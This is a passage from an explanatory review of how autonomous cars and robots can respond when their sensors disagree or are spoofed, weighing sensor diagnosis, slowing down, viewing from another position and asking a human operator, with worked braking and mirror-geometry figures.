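Other sensor combinations depend on the camera. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five camera-radar systems by disturbing one sensor at a time in recorded data. Moderate camera disturbances, mostly blur, caused severe errors, while radar disturbances had much smaller effects. An attacker would therefore target the camera, and the radar would not reliably correct the resulting errors. The paper recommends estimating each sensor's reliability, checking for consistency and switching to a reduced mode when a sensor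 fails, but it does not test these measures.

Possenti and colleagues recommend a separate diagnosis step that looks for the cause of a fault, after which the software can give the unreliable sensor less weight. This works for a frozen camera but is riskier against spoofing, because an attacker who makes a healthy sensor look faulty could get the software to ignore it.

### Slow down, look again or ask

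Slowing down is the easiest response to justify because it doesn't require knowing which sensor is right. A car at 50 km/h that brakes gently at 2 m/s² for two seconds slows to about 36 km/h and covers 24 m. In that time, the software can make 20 more comparisons, and the distance the car needs to stop by braking hard falls from 14 to 7 m. The car can therefore slow gently first and still stop in time if the doubtful obstacle is more than about 31 m away, but it has to decide sooner if the obstacle is closer.

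This defence is argued from braking distances and has not been tested. It also depends on the planner. In their survey of 121 papers, Zhang and colleagues note that a phantom usually has to be close to cause hard braking. But if a distant phantom seems to move towards the vehicle, the prediction module can predict an imminent collision. Tracking can also make an intermittent error look continuous. A system that slows down for a doubtful object should therefore pass that uncertainty through to the planner, or later modules may still trigger an emergency stop.

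Looking again from another angle provides new information where waiting does not. A picture in perspective is correct from only one position, and a phantom in a mirror is visible only through the mirror. If a robot is d₁ from a flat mirror of width w, and the phantom is d₂ behind it, the robot loses sight of any given point of the phantom after moving sideways by at most

b = w(d₁ + d₂) / d₂

If a mirror is 0.6 m wide and 3 m away, and the phantom appears 2 m behind it, a robot that moves 1.5 m sideways will no longer see the phantom. It would still see a real object from there unless something blocked the view. A warehouse robot may have room for this move, but a car in a traffic lane usually doesn't.

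The experimental evidence on whether a different view helps is indirect. Cao, Wang and colleagues suggest adding cameras and lidars at other positions, which might make their altered objects harder to design, but they did not test this and don't consider it a complete solution. Their attack kept an average success rate above 95% as the vehicle's position changed, but the sideways changes were at most 10 cm, so the result is weak evidence about a robot that moves 1.5 metres to check. A different view also wouldn't resolve the sensors' disagreement at a glass door, where both are right from either side.

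A human can provide information that the sensors can't, such as whether somebody has just installed a mirror. Asking one works best when the robot can wait safely. If each robot raised three false alarms an hour, a fleet of 50 would generate 150 calls an hour, or one every 24 seconds, so the sensor comparison has to be fairly accurate before a person can help.

None of these studies measured how quickly or accurately people resolve conflicts between sensors. In a moving car there may be no time to ask a person, and few people in the survey about the dirty road patch said they would take over when shown its less visible versions. A remote operator has more time if the robot has stopped, but needs the lidar data as well as the video, because a painted wall can look like an open road on video too.
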